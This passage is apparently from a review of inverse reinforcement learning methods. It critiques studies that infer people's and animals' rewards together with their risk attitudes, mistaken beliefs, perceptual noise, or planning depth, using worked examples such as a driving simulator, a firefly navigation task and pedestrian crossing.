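| €50, or an even chance of €110 or nothing | Takes the €50 | Takes the €50 | Takes the €50 |
| €500, or an even chance of €1,100 or nothing | Takes the €500 | Takes the €500 | Gambles |
| €1,050, or an even chance of €1,110 or €1,000 | Gambles | Takes the €1,050 | Takes the €1,050 |

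The second offer multiplies every amount by ten. The gamble's average advantage grows from €5 to €50, but Lena would still give up only €10 to avoid the suspense. The third offer adds €1,000 to every outcome. The square-root curve is almost straight between €1,000 and €1,110, so it now gives her little reason to be cautious.

Raising the prize is a less reliable test. Someone with a weight of 0.42 would accept an even chance of €150, while someone with a square-root utility would refuse it. But someone with a weight of 0.25 would refuse it too. That person and the square-root person would make the same choice between any certain sum s and an even chance of a prize x or nothing, because ½√x is greater than √s exactly when x/4 is greater than s.

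An assistant that manages Lena's money should act differently depending on which explanation is right. If she misjudges the odds, it would do better to gamble for her. If each extra euro matters less to her than the last, it should take the €50. If she only dislikes the suspense, it could gamble and tell her the result afterwards.

Peterson and colleagues could fit separate curves for money and probability because their participants knew every payoff. Fitting these curves is harder when the researcher also has to infer the payoffs.

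### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, model people with a coherent risk measure, a tool from finance. It turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number:

ρ(Z) = the largest value of E_q[Z] for any q in P

Here q is a probability distribution over what might happen, and P is a set of such distributions, called the risk envelope. The person judges each action by its highest expected cost under any distribution in P. She is risk-neutral if P contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst possible outcome if P contains every distribution. This family of risk measures also includes conditional value-at-risk, the average cost in the worst share α of cases.

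For example, suppose a driver can stay close to the car in front, with a penalty of 10 if it brakes and 1 if it doesn't, or hang back, with a penalty of 5 either way. If the car brakes 30% of the time, staying close has an average penalty of 3.7, so a risk-neutral driver stays close. A driver whose set includes braking probabilities from 20% to 60% uses 60% to evaluate staying close, gets an expected penalty of 6.4, and hangs back. A risk-neutral driver would also hang back if the penalty for being close when the car brakes were 20 instead of 10.

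Some choices show that a person is using a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Singh and colleagues describe the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black wins. No single belief about the second urn explains both preferences, because the urn would have to hold fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones. A set in which the chance of red runs from 40% to 60% explains both if people judge each urn by its worst case. Whichever colour wins, the second urn is then worth $4 and the first is worth $5.

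A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one action costs no more than another whatever happens, it counts as no riskier.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- The risk of two costs together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Lena's extra offers test the second and third conditions. A square-root utility violates the second, and a fixed dislike of gambling violates the third. Of the three explanations, only the weight of 0.42 is compatible with a coherent risk measure applied to euros. Researchers can allow for the other two only by building them into the cost function.

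### Inferring the set and the costs

Suppose the costs in the driving example are known and the driver stays close. Her worst expected cost for staying close must then be at most 5, so her set cannot contain a braking probability above 44%. Singh and colleagues' first algorithm uses the same idea for actions that vary continuously. It starts with all possible distributions. For each observed action, it calculates the highest worst-case cost the action could have had while still being her best choice, then removes every distribution that would give the action a higher expected cost. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the algorithm got close to the true set after about 20 observed choices. Singh and colleagues also proved that, under certain technical conditions, unlimited observations would let the algorithm predict the person's actions perfectly. The proof assumes that the costs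 are known and that she never makes a random mistake.

When the costs are unknown, the algorithm treats them as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close or falling behind. The trouble is that each weight appears only in a product with a probability. A weight of 0.5 and a probability of 40% give the same product as a weight of 0.4 and a probability of 50%. The algorithm therefore treats each product as a separate unknown, which it calls z:

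z(outcome, feature) = probability of outcome × weight of feature

The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the weights. Summing a feature's products over all outcomes therefore gives its weight, and summing an outcome's products over all features gives its probability. These values are exact only if the products are correct, which the algorithm does not guarantee. In a simulation with 200 observed choices and three features, the estimated weights were close to the true ones.

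An earlier version of the method separated costs from attitude to risk more simply. Once the car in front has made its move, the driver briefly faces no uncertainty, so her reaction depends on her costs but not on her attitude to risk. The researchers estimated the costs from these reactions, then inferred the set from her actions before each move.

### Following an erratic driver

Ten people tested the approach in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting or passing it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front carried on as before (30% probability), accelerated (30%), slowed down (30%) or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for a minute to train the program and another to test it.

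For this task, Singh and colleagues fitted the cost weights and the risk envelope together, choosing the values that made the observed driving most likely under Boltzmann noise. The envelope set lower and upper limits on the probability of each manoeuvre. They modelled each driver as looking two manoeuvres ahead. For comparison, they fitted a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers. It reduced the average error by 3% to 22%, depending on the driver, and by 11% on average. The biggest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. According to the fitted envelope, this driver acted as though the probability of slowing down was between 50% and 85%. The smallest improvement was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and whose envelope showed no clear bias.

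The experiment with the earlier version also had ten participants, who used a joystick. The risk-sensitive model did better than the risk-neutral model for eight of them, by up to about 30%. For one of the other two, its error was twice as large as the risk-neutral model's, and the inferred set covered nearly every possible distribution.

A model can predict a driver's behavior better without having inferred the right costs. The next table gives the weights that the two models inferred in the simulator study for driver A, who stayed six car lengths back, and driver B, for whom predictions improved by 13%.

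| Feature | A, risk-neutral | A, risk-sensitive | B, risk-neutral | B, risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Falling behind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Difference in speed | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For driver A, the costs match in the two models, which differ only in attitude to risk. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that adjusting the costs alone cannot explain the driving. For driver B, the costs themselves differ. Falling behind matters slightly more than being too close in the risk-neutral model, and about nine times as much in the risk-sensitive model. The features have different scales, so these ratios are not directly meaningful, but the change between models is. The drivers were told about both goals but not how to balance them, so there is no true value to check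 either model against.

Driver B's envelope is also hard to interpret. It assigns a very low probability to the car in front slowing down and barely constrains the probability that it accelerates. Singh and colleagues explain the driver's early braking as caution about this uncertainty, but someone who hardly expects the car in front to slow down has little reason to brake in advance. The envelope may be compensating for something the model leaves out.

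The comparison also doesn't distinguish an attitude to risk from a mistaken belief. After a minute or two of practice, a risk-neutral driver could keep her distance because she wrongly thought that the other car slows down 60% of the time. Singh and colleagues did not test a risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities. If such a model had predicted equally well, the improvement would show only that drivers misjudged the odds.

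### Prospect theory with known rewards

Coherent risk measures leave no room for the distinction between gains and losses that is central to prospect theory. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a model of people based on cumulative prospect theory, which changes both rewards and probabilities:

v(r) = r^α for gains, and v(r) = −λ|r|^η for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

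The model uses a separate value of γ for losses. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61. With that value, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42, as in Lena's example, and a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, so a person underweights likely gains and overweights unlikely ones.

In one of Kwon and colleagues' studies, 30 people answered online questions that asked them to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They could stop and pay a late fee, or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was better on average. Prospect theory fitted these answers much better than Boltzmann rationality. But the Boltzmann model never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half, so almost any model without this restriction would have done better. When the light had a 95%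 chance of turning red and stopping was the better choice, the two models did equally well.

In another study, people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower, and ten people in the laboratory built it in 75% of trials. Compared with a robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality, a robot that expected this preference got in people's way less, moved its arm a shorter distance, and let them finish sooner.

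However, prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates predicts the opposite choice. With α = 0.88, the stable tower has a value of 14.0. The 20% chance of success gets a weight of 0.26, which gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7. Either these people had unusual attitudes to risk, or they cared about something besides points, such as keeping the tower from falling. The robot's model can fit their choices in either case, but only as the result of attitudes to risk, because Kwon and colleagues treat the rewards and probabilities as known and fit only the distortions.

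Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of model to sequences of decisions. They apply a prospect-theory curve to how much better or worse each step turns out than expected. They too take the rewards as given and infer the curve's shape from behaviour. One of their examples uses real Uber prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., but simulates the passengers, who decide whether to ride or wait for a lower price.

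Ratliff and Mazumdar also tested the effect of assuming the wrong curve. They simulated an agent with a prospect-theory curve in a grid world and fitted both that kind of curve and an exponential one, which cannot bend one way for gains and the other way for losses. Both fitted models had the same most likely route as the agent, so checking only that route would not have revealed the mistake. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the agent's action probabilities and the model's was 0.015 with the right kind of curve and 0.054 with the wrong one.

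### Learning a utility from several environments

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model a person who chooses actions to maximise

E[U(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H)]

The R's are the rewards at each of H steps, and the utility function U describes her attitude to risk. She is risk-averse if U flattens as the total reward grows and risk-seeking if it steepens.

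In this model, Lena's choices can depend on how much she has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. Lena's third offer tests for the same pattern. Standard IRL models cannot represent this pattern unless the state includes past earnings.

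When the outcome of every action is certain, the utility function does not affect which behaviour is best. Choices without risk can therefore reveal what someone wants but not her attitude to risk. This is why the earlier driving method could estimate costs from drivers' reactions alone.

Many utility functions can usually explain a person's behaviour under risk in a single environment. Some of them make different predictions once the rewards or the transition probabilities change, so observing the person in several environments narrows the range. For example, suppose Lena's utility has the form x^a. She refuses to give up €50 for an even chance of €110, so a must be below 0.88. If she would give it up for an even chance of €250, a must also be above 0.43.

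Lazzati and Metelli assume the rewards are known. They describe inferring the reward and the utility together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and present their work as a step towards it.

### Rewards that are themselves random

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix the attitude to risk and infer the reward, which can vary each time someone takes the same action in the same state. Methods that use only average rewards cannot distinguish an action that always gives a reward of 5 from one that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability.

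Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well on average as the program's own policy. Wu and colleagues require more: for every level z, the demonstrator should be no more likely than the program to end up with a total reward of z or less. This is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it means that anyone who prefers more reward to less would choose the demonstrator's results, whatever their attitude to risk. The program penalises violations of this condition:

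loss = ∫ max(0, F_demonstrator(z) − F_program(z)) dz

F(z) is the probability that the total is z or less. The program adjusts the reward distributions to reduce this loss while keeping them close to a prior.

The program also learns a policy, which requires a risk measure. Wu and colleagues choose one before each run, normally the average return in the worst 5% of cases. They test the method on synthetic tasks, neurobehavioural recordings and simulated robots.

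The choice of risk measure affects how an inferred reward should be interpreted. Suppose an agent prefers a certain reward of 4 to an action with an unknown reward. If the agent is risk-neutral, the unknown reward must average less than 4. If it considers only the worst 5% of cases, the unknown reward could average 5, with 0 and 10 equally likely. An observer cannot tell from this preference alone whether the agent avoids the action because its reward is low on average or because its reward is unpredictable.

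### Fitting reward weights and prospect theory together

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, infer both the reward and the attitude to risk of a simulated user, who compares pairs of actions by a robot moving among simulated pedestrians. Each action has 50 simulated outcomes, described by five features that include progress, distance from people and collisions. One program assumes that the user averages the rewards of the outcomes. The other fits the five reward weights and the parameters of prospect theory together.

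This study uses a different formula for the probability weights, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^δ). With δ = 0.69, the value Tung and colleagues list for losses, a collision in one of the 50 outcomes has a weight of about 8% instead of 2%. A program that assumes averaging can explain the user's caution by making collisions nearly four times as bad as they are to her. But when the chance of a collision is 50%, her weight for it is 46%, close to the true probability, so the program would overestimate her aversion about fourfold.

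In the experiments, the program whose assumption matched the user's behavior had lower regret. The averaging program probably did better with users who averaged because the extra parameters of prospect theory made learning less efficient. When users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory program improved steadily with more comparisons, while the averaging program's regret stayed higher.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the prospect-theory program can separate reward weights from sensitivity to risk. They measure regret, which compares the actions that the program and the user would choose. A program with wrong weights and wrong risk parameters could still choose well if the errors cancelled, so regret does not test the separation directly. They knew the true weights and could have compared them with the inferred ones, but they report only regret. They leave tests with people to future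 work.

### What each study inferred and what it assumed

| Study | Inferred from behaviour | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Cost weights and a set of probabilities | The cost features and a coherent risk measure |
| Kwon and colleagues | Distortions of rewards and probabilities | The rewards, the true probabilities and prospect theory |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | A curve for gains and losses | The rewards and the type of curve |
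| Lazzati and Metelli | A utility function | The rewards and maximisation of expected utility |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward distributions | The risk measure |
| Tung and colleagues | Reward weights and prospect-theory parameters | The reward features and prospect theory |

The studies by Singh et al. and by Kwon et al. used real people, while those by Ratliff and Mazumdar and by Tung et al. used simulated people. Of the six studies, only Singh et al. inferred both what real people wanted and how they treated risk, and they could check only the predictions, not the inferred rewards or risk attitudes themselves.

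The explanation for Lena's refusal would also depend largely on which family of risk models the researcher assumed. A coherent risk measure applied to euros explains it by how she treats the probabilities, while Lazzati and Metelli's model explains it by the curvature of her utility function. Prospect theory allows any mixture of the two. None of these models accounts for a dislike of gambling itself unless the researcher adds it to the reward.

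## Experiments that fit beliefs or foresight together with the reward

A false belief or a short planning horizon can look like an unusual preference, just as caution can. An animal that seldom opens a feeding box may think food rarely appears there, or it may find its button tiring to press. Reddy and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in Lunar Lander by fixing the players' goal. Researchers cannot be sure what an animal wants or how much it minds effort, so some have tried to infer its beliefs and rewards together.

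### Rational behaviour in a misunderstood world

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal does the best it can according to its own picture of the task, which may be wrong. One list of numbers, θ, describes that picture together with the animal's rewards and costs. The animal cannot see everything, so it acts on a belief b, the probability it gives to each possible state of the world:

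π(a | b) ∝ exp( Q(b, a; θ) / τ )

Q is the value of action a, calculated from the animal's own assumptions and costs, and 1/τ corresponds to the rationality coefficient β. The program starts with a guess at θ and calculates what the animal probably believed at each moment. It then adjusts θ to make the observed actions more likely, and repeats both steps until θ stops changing.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated forager with two boxes. Food appeared in each box and vanished at random, and a coloured light gave an unreliable signal of whether food was there. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per step and vanished with a probability of 0.05, but the forager believed these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. It received a reward of 1 for each portion of food, and lost 0.3 for each button press and 0.2 for each move.

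The program approximately recovered the forager's beliefs and costs from 5,000 steps of behaviour. The remaining errors offset one another. The program overestimated how often the forager expected food to appear in the boxes and underestimated how often the forager expected it to vanish, but it also overestimated the cost of pressing the button. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second forager with the inferred numbers, it chose each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place and left similar gaps between presses. Comparing behaviour in this way would therefore not reveal the errors.

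A simplified forager shows how a belief and the penalty for pressing a button can offset each other. It sees no coloured lights, does not think ahead, and presses the button as soon as the value of the food it expects exceeds the penalty. The table gives the chance of food in the first box after the forager has emptied it.

| Steps since the box was emptied | Chance according to the forager | True chance |
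|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% |
| 3 | 44% | 37% |

With a cost of 0.3, the forager presses after two steps, as would a forager with correct beliefs and a cost of 0.25. They would behave differently if the portions were smaller. If each portion were worth 0.4, the first forager would need a 75% chance of food to make a press worthwhile, but it believes the chance never rises above 67%, so it would never press. The second would need a 62.5% chance and would press after nine steps.

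### Steering to a remembered firefly

In real experiments, researchers also do not know exactly what the animal perceived. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to handle this uncertainty, using a navigation task from neuroscience. A "firefly" blinks somewhere on the virtual ground, and the player has to steer to that spot and stop there. The ground's flickering texture shows how fast the player is moving but provides no landmarks, so she has to track her position by adding up her own movements, and she becomes less certain of it as she goes.

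The program works in four steps:

1. Describe a whole family of players by the numbers in θ, which cover their rewards, what they think the controls do, and how noisy their perception is.
2. Train one neural network to play well as every member of the family, by giving it θ as an input.
3. Take a guess at θ and generate 50 versions of what the recorded player might have seen and believed along her path.
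4. Adjust θ to increase the score below, then return to step 3.

score = Σ [ log O(o | s; θ) + log π(a | b; θ) ]

The first term measures how plausible each imagined observation o is, given the player's true position s. The second measures how well the resulting belief b explains what she did. Step 2 takes the most computing, but researchers only have to do it once and can then try each new θ without training a new player.

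Kwon and colleagues accurately recovered the player's parameters from 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 recorded time points for each. The recorded player was a simulation from the family of players the program fits, so this does not show that monkeys or people belong to that family. Every player in the family had a fixed discount factor of 0.99, so the program would have to attribute an impatient player's behavior to something else.

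Suppose a real player keeps stopping 20% short of the firefly. She may think the joystick carries her faster than it does, or she may dislike pushing it and hope she is close enough. The first explanation predicts she will fall short by the same percentage at every distance, at least if she pays little attention to the moving ground. The second predicts she will make more effort for a bigger prize. Data from only one distance and one prize size could not distinguish the two explanations.

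### Monkeys and people on the same task

In *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) fitted the model to monkeys that steered with a joystick, and it reproduced their behaviour well. According to the fitted model, a monkey changes how much it relies on what it sees when the controls behave unexpectedly, and it values fireflies straight ahead more than those to the side. Researchers cannot confirm this preference by asking the monkey, which might instead find turning tiring or be less sure where it is after a turn.

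Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, compared 14 autistic people with 25 non-autistic people. For both forward movement and turning, they estimated what each person thought the joystick did, how noisy the person's movement and vision were, and how much the person minded moving the joystick. For each estimate, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty. Combining all the estimates separated the groups better. People's beliefs about how the joystick affected turning contributed most to this separation, and how much they minded using the joystick to turn was also among the larger contributions.

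The researchers chose the combination that best separated these 39 people. A combination chosen this way will separate two groups somewhat even if they do not really differ, so a convincing test would apply it to new people, which the 2024 paper does not do.

A longer study, *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2026), found that the groups differed in their detailed paths but not measurably in overall performance. Autistic participants moved more often and more abruptly, which was explained in the model by a lower cost of action. Chen, Noel and colleagues argue that earlier models wrongly assumed both groups were trying to optimise the same thing. A diagnosis is evidence from outside the task that can confirm that the groups differ, but it cannot show whether they differ in their costs, beliefs or perception.

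### Learning less or minding effort more

Research on how older people learn movements shows that this problem arises with real data. Healy, Berniker and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning vs. minding*, begin with a simple control problem. Someone tries to keep a cursor on a mark, but the cursor drifts away faster the farther it is from the mark. She has learned a proportion ε of the drift and gives error a weight of q and effort a weight of r. When the cursor is at distance x, and both the drift rate and the strength of the control are 1, her best correction is

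u = −( ε + √(ε² + q/r) ) x

Many combinations of ε and q/r give the same correction. The table lists three that give a correction of 3 times the distance, and shows what each person would do if error mattered twice as much to her.

| Proportion learned | Weight of error relative to effort | Correction now | Correction if error mattered twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
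| 80% | 4.2 | 3.00 | 3.81 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

No amount of data from the original task would distinguish these people. Paying them more for accuracy might, but only if the researcher knew how much the payment changed the weight they give to errors.

Healy and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the model to an earlier experiment in which younger and older adults reached for a target while holding a robotic handle. The robot pushed the hand sideways with a force that increased with the hand's speed. After long practice, the older adults still strayed an average of 1.20 cm from a straight line, and the younger adults 0.55 cm. The original researchers concluded that the older adults had learned less.

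In the new analysis, the younger adults could have learned between 65% and 90% of the robot's push, and the older adults between 60% and 85%. With suitable costs, every value in these ranges reproduced the recorded movements. The two groups may therefore have learned equally well, with the older adults less willing to spend effort on a straight path. Healy and colleagues cite one earlier study in which older adults weighed effort more heavily than younger ones did. Separate evidence of this kind about costs can narrow the ranges, which the movements alone do not.

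### Poor perception and the cost of effort

A person's uncertainty about what she perceives can also be confused with her costs. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, developed a method to separate the two. One of their test cases is the light–dark task, in which an agent can detour to a place where it sees better before heading for its goal.

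Suppose two people cross a dark room to reach a switch. A detour past a lamp adds 3 metres but ensures that they find the switch. Anyone who misses it loses 10 points.

| Person | Chance of missing in the dark | Loss the detour would prevent | Cost per metre | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good eyesight, walks easily | 20% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Poor eyesight, finds walking hard | 60% | 6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

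Both people walk straight to the switch, so their routes do not distinguish them, but the second person misses it three times as often. The variation in people's movements therefore contains information about perception that their average path does not.

Most IRL methods would lose this information, because they attribute all variation to Boltzmann noise in the choice of actions. Straub and colleagues model noise in the senses and in the muscles separately, along with some Boltzmann noise. Their program uses only the person's movements as data, so the researcher does not need to observe her muscle commands.

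At each moment, the program keeps a probability distribution over what the person believes about her position. It uses this to predict her next movement, compares the prediction with what she did, and updates the distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of all her movements gives the likelihood of a particular set of costs and noise levels, and the program searches for the set with the highest likelihood. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats the person's world as approximately linear around her expected path.

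Straub and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, and on models of human navigation and reaching. In the light–dark task, the method could separate perceptual uncertainty from costs. It still depends on the researcher's description of how the person's senses and muscles work. For instance, if a person misses the switch because she is distracted, the method may infer that she sees badly.

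### Evidence from brains, eyes and questions

Brain recordings might help check inferred beliefs. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) proposes a way to look in neural activity for the beliefs that inverse rational control infers from behaviour. Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, told Baylor College of Medicine that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations change in parallel, researchers can be more confident in the model. The demonstration so far has used simulated agents for both the behaviour and the "neural" data, and the method recovered their beliefs, rewards and internal computations.

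Even good recordings might not separate a belief from a cost. In the forager's table, the believed and true chances of food rise almost together, so a brain signal that tracked one would track the other nearly as well. Researchers could not tell which one it tracked unless they knew which probability each level of the signal stood for.

Eye movements are easier to record. Kwon and colleagues cite research on the firefly task in which primates' gaze reflected their changing beliefs. If a player's eyes follow a point short of the firefly, she probably believes it is there. If they follow the firefly's true position and she stops short anyway, dislike of effort becomes a more plausible explanation.

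*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* tries to determine from behaviour whether someone is minimising errors in position or velocity. Researchers can tell human participants which strategy to use, which gives a known answer against which to test the inference. They can also ask participants afterwards which strategy they used, but this is less reliable, since people may not know what guided a movement that took half a second.

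### A reward shared by several planning depths

A person may understand the world perfectly but not look far enough ahead. Kim and colleagues, whose 52 pedestrians and 47 drivers appeared earlier, infer a reward for each participant together with how far ahead the participant looks. Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which two parts of a program train against each other. One part learns a reward by trying to tell the person's moves from the program's, using

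D = exp(r) / ( exp(r) + π )

D is the estimated probability that a move came from the person, r is the move's reward, and π is the probability that the program's policy makes that move. Training raises the reward of moves that the person makes more often than the program does. The policy learns to collect this reward, so its moves become harder to tell from the person's.

Standard AIRL has one policy with no limit on its foresight, while SC-AIRL has four policies with different limits, all trained on the same reward. For the pedestrians, the policies add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For the drivers, the limits range from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A small network called a router sets the weight of each policy in each situation. For example, if the policy with the shortest foresight steps forward 90% of the time and the one with the longest does so 30% of the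 time, weights of 25% and 75% give a 45% chance of a step forward.

The table shows how often each program's most likely move was the one the person made, in episodes that it had not seen.

| Program | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, with a mixture that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
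| Rule based on time to collision, without a reward | 48.5% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, most of the improvement over standard AIRL came with a single fixed depth of foresight. Some of that improvement may not come from foresight, because standard AIRL's reward includes an extra term that the other versions leave out. For drivers, letting the depth change with the situation contributed about half of the improvement. But a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicted drivers' moves better than any of the programs that learned a reward.

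### What the planning depth measures

Each policy also learns to estimate the reward that will come after its planning depth. Kim and colleagues show that if these estimates were perfect, the depth would on average make no difference to how a policy rates its actions. The depth therefore controls how much a policy relies on rewards it has counted rather than on an imperfect estimate. This may resemble human foresight, since people also fall back on rough impressions of what comes later. But the router can improve its predictions using any difference between the four policies, including differences that arose by chance in training. Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

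They correlated two measures of depth with questionnaires. The first is how much a person's depth varies between situations, and the second is how her depth near a vehicle compares with her depth in safer situations.

| Task and measure | Trait | Correlation | Correlation with task score held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, variation in depth | Anxiety | −0.295 (p = 0.033) | −0.225 (p = 0.108) |
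| Crossing, change in depth near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | −0.175 (p = 0.214) | −0.245 (p = 0.080) |
| Overtaking, change in depth near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | +0.290 (p = 0.048) | +0.423 (p = 0.003) |

The correlation with anxiety is modest and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.53 to −0.02. It can also arise if anxious people have a different overall mix of depths but adjust it to the situation no less than other people do.

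The two correlations with impulsivity have opposite signs. Kim and colleagues point out that pedestrians as a group shifted towards shorter foresight near a vehicle, while drivers shifted towards longer foresight, so in both tasks more impulsive people shifted more strongly in the same direction as their group. This explanation is possible but less natural than the idea that impulsive people look less far ahead.

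The strongest correlation also involves the least stable measure. When the researchers retrained the program on the same drivers, the change in depth was only weakly reproducible, with values between 0.17 and 0.28. If these are correlations between training runs, the three-run average the researchers used would have a reliability of about 0.4 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.42 with such a noisy measure would imply an underlying correlation of 0.6 or 0.7, which seems too high between a questionnaire and a driving game.

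### Learning the reward before the foresight

SC-AIRL learns the reward and the router in separate stages. It first trains the reward and the four policies, treating all depths as equally likely in every situation. It then freezes the reward and policies and fits the router.

Kim and colleagues also trained all parts of the program together for the pedestrians, using two types of router. The programs trained in separate stages predicted 76.8% and 76.7% of moves, compared with 72.6% and 71.9% for those trained jointly. These figures are higher than those above because they include episodes from the training data. When the programs crossed the road by themselves, the two approaches matched people's success rates about equally well. In joint training, each change in the router alters the signal the policies learn from, so the parts of the program may keep disturbing one another. The researchers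 did not tune the joint schedule for each type of router, and a better schedule might have narrowed the gap.

Separate training is a drawback for anyone interested in the reward, because SC-AIRL estimates the reward under a fixed assumption about foresight. If a pedestrian always looks two steps ahead, the program still learns her reward as though she used all four depths equally, and the router's later estimate of her foresight cannot correct it. Reddy and colleagues also did better in two stages, but their first stage used known rewards to learn the players' beliefs, whereas in SC-AIRL neither the reward nor the foresight is known at the start.

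Better imitation does not show that separate training found a better reward. The game's score only partly indicates what participants wanted. It rewarded pedestrians for progress and for finishing early and penalised collisions, but each person may have weighed these differently. In addition to the learned reward, the program's policies got a bonus for success and a penalty for a collision or for running out of time, given at the end of each crossing. The policies would therefore still avoid cars even if a participant's learned reward left out her fear of being hit.

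Kim and colleagues instead compared the rewards that SC-AIRL and standard AIRL learned for the same person. The average correlation between them was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly below the correlation between repeated runs of SC-AIRL. The learned reward therefore hardly depended on which of the two planners the researchers assumed. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods used the same recordings and could share a mistake.

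The learned reward did more than reproduce the pedestrians' behaviour. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten kinds, by the part of the road and how close the cars were. The reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they stepped forward in six. This is consistent with people wanting to cross and waiting only because of what might happen next. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have identified the true reward, and they advise against using the learned one in a different environment.

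### Estimating how much a player computes

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, measure a person's limits by how much computation she does before she acts. They start with a planning method that improves its answer the longer it runs, and treat the moment at which a person stops as a hidden quantity:

P(a | goal) = Σ P(k) π_k(a | goal)

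Here π_k is what the planner would do after k rounds of computation, and P(k) is how often the person stops after k rounds. The program learns P(k) together with people's goals. This model fits a chess player well if she misses traps four moves deep but never misses traps two moves deep. Boltzmann noise fits her badly, because it assumes that the probability of a mistake depends only on how bad the mistake is.

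Jacob and colleagues applied the model to routes, the intended meaning of people's utterances, and human chess games. The model predicted people's behavior at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures of players' skill and task difficulty. A chess rating is a better check than a questionnaire because it is based on games the player won or lost. Like the questionnaires, though, it can be used to check only the inferred limit, not the inferred goal.

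### One reward for people with different patience

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) represent foresight by the discount factor γ. They assume that several people want the same thing but differ in patience, and infer the shared reward and each person's discount factor. Earlier researchers had proved that if the discount factors are known, two people with different ones can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues study the case where the factors are unknown.

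If the researcher assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains everyone's behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be wrong. The first outcome reveals the mistake, but the second can hide it, as in this invented example. Two people can each give up 4 units of reward now to gain 10 on the next step. Their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the trade is worth 1 to the first and 4 to the second, and with β = 1 they accept it 73% and 98% of the time. A researcher who thinks their discount factors are 0.6 and 0.9 can explain both rates exactly with a gain of 10 and a loss of 5 instead of 4.

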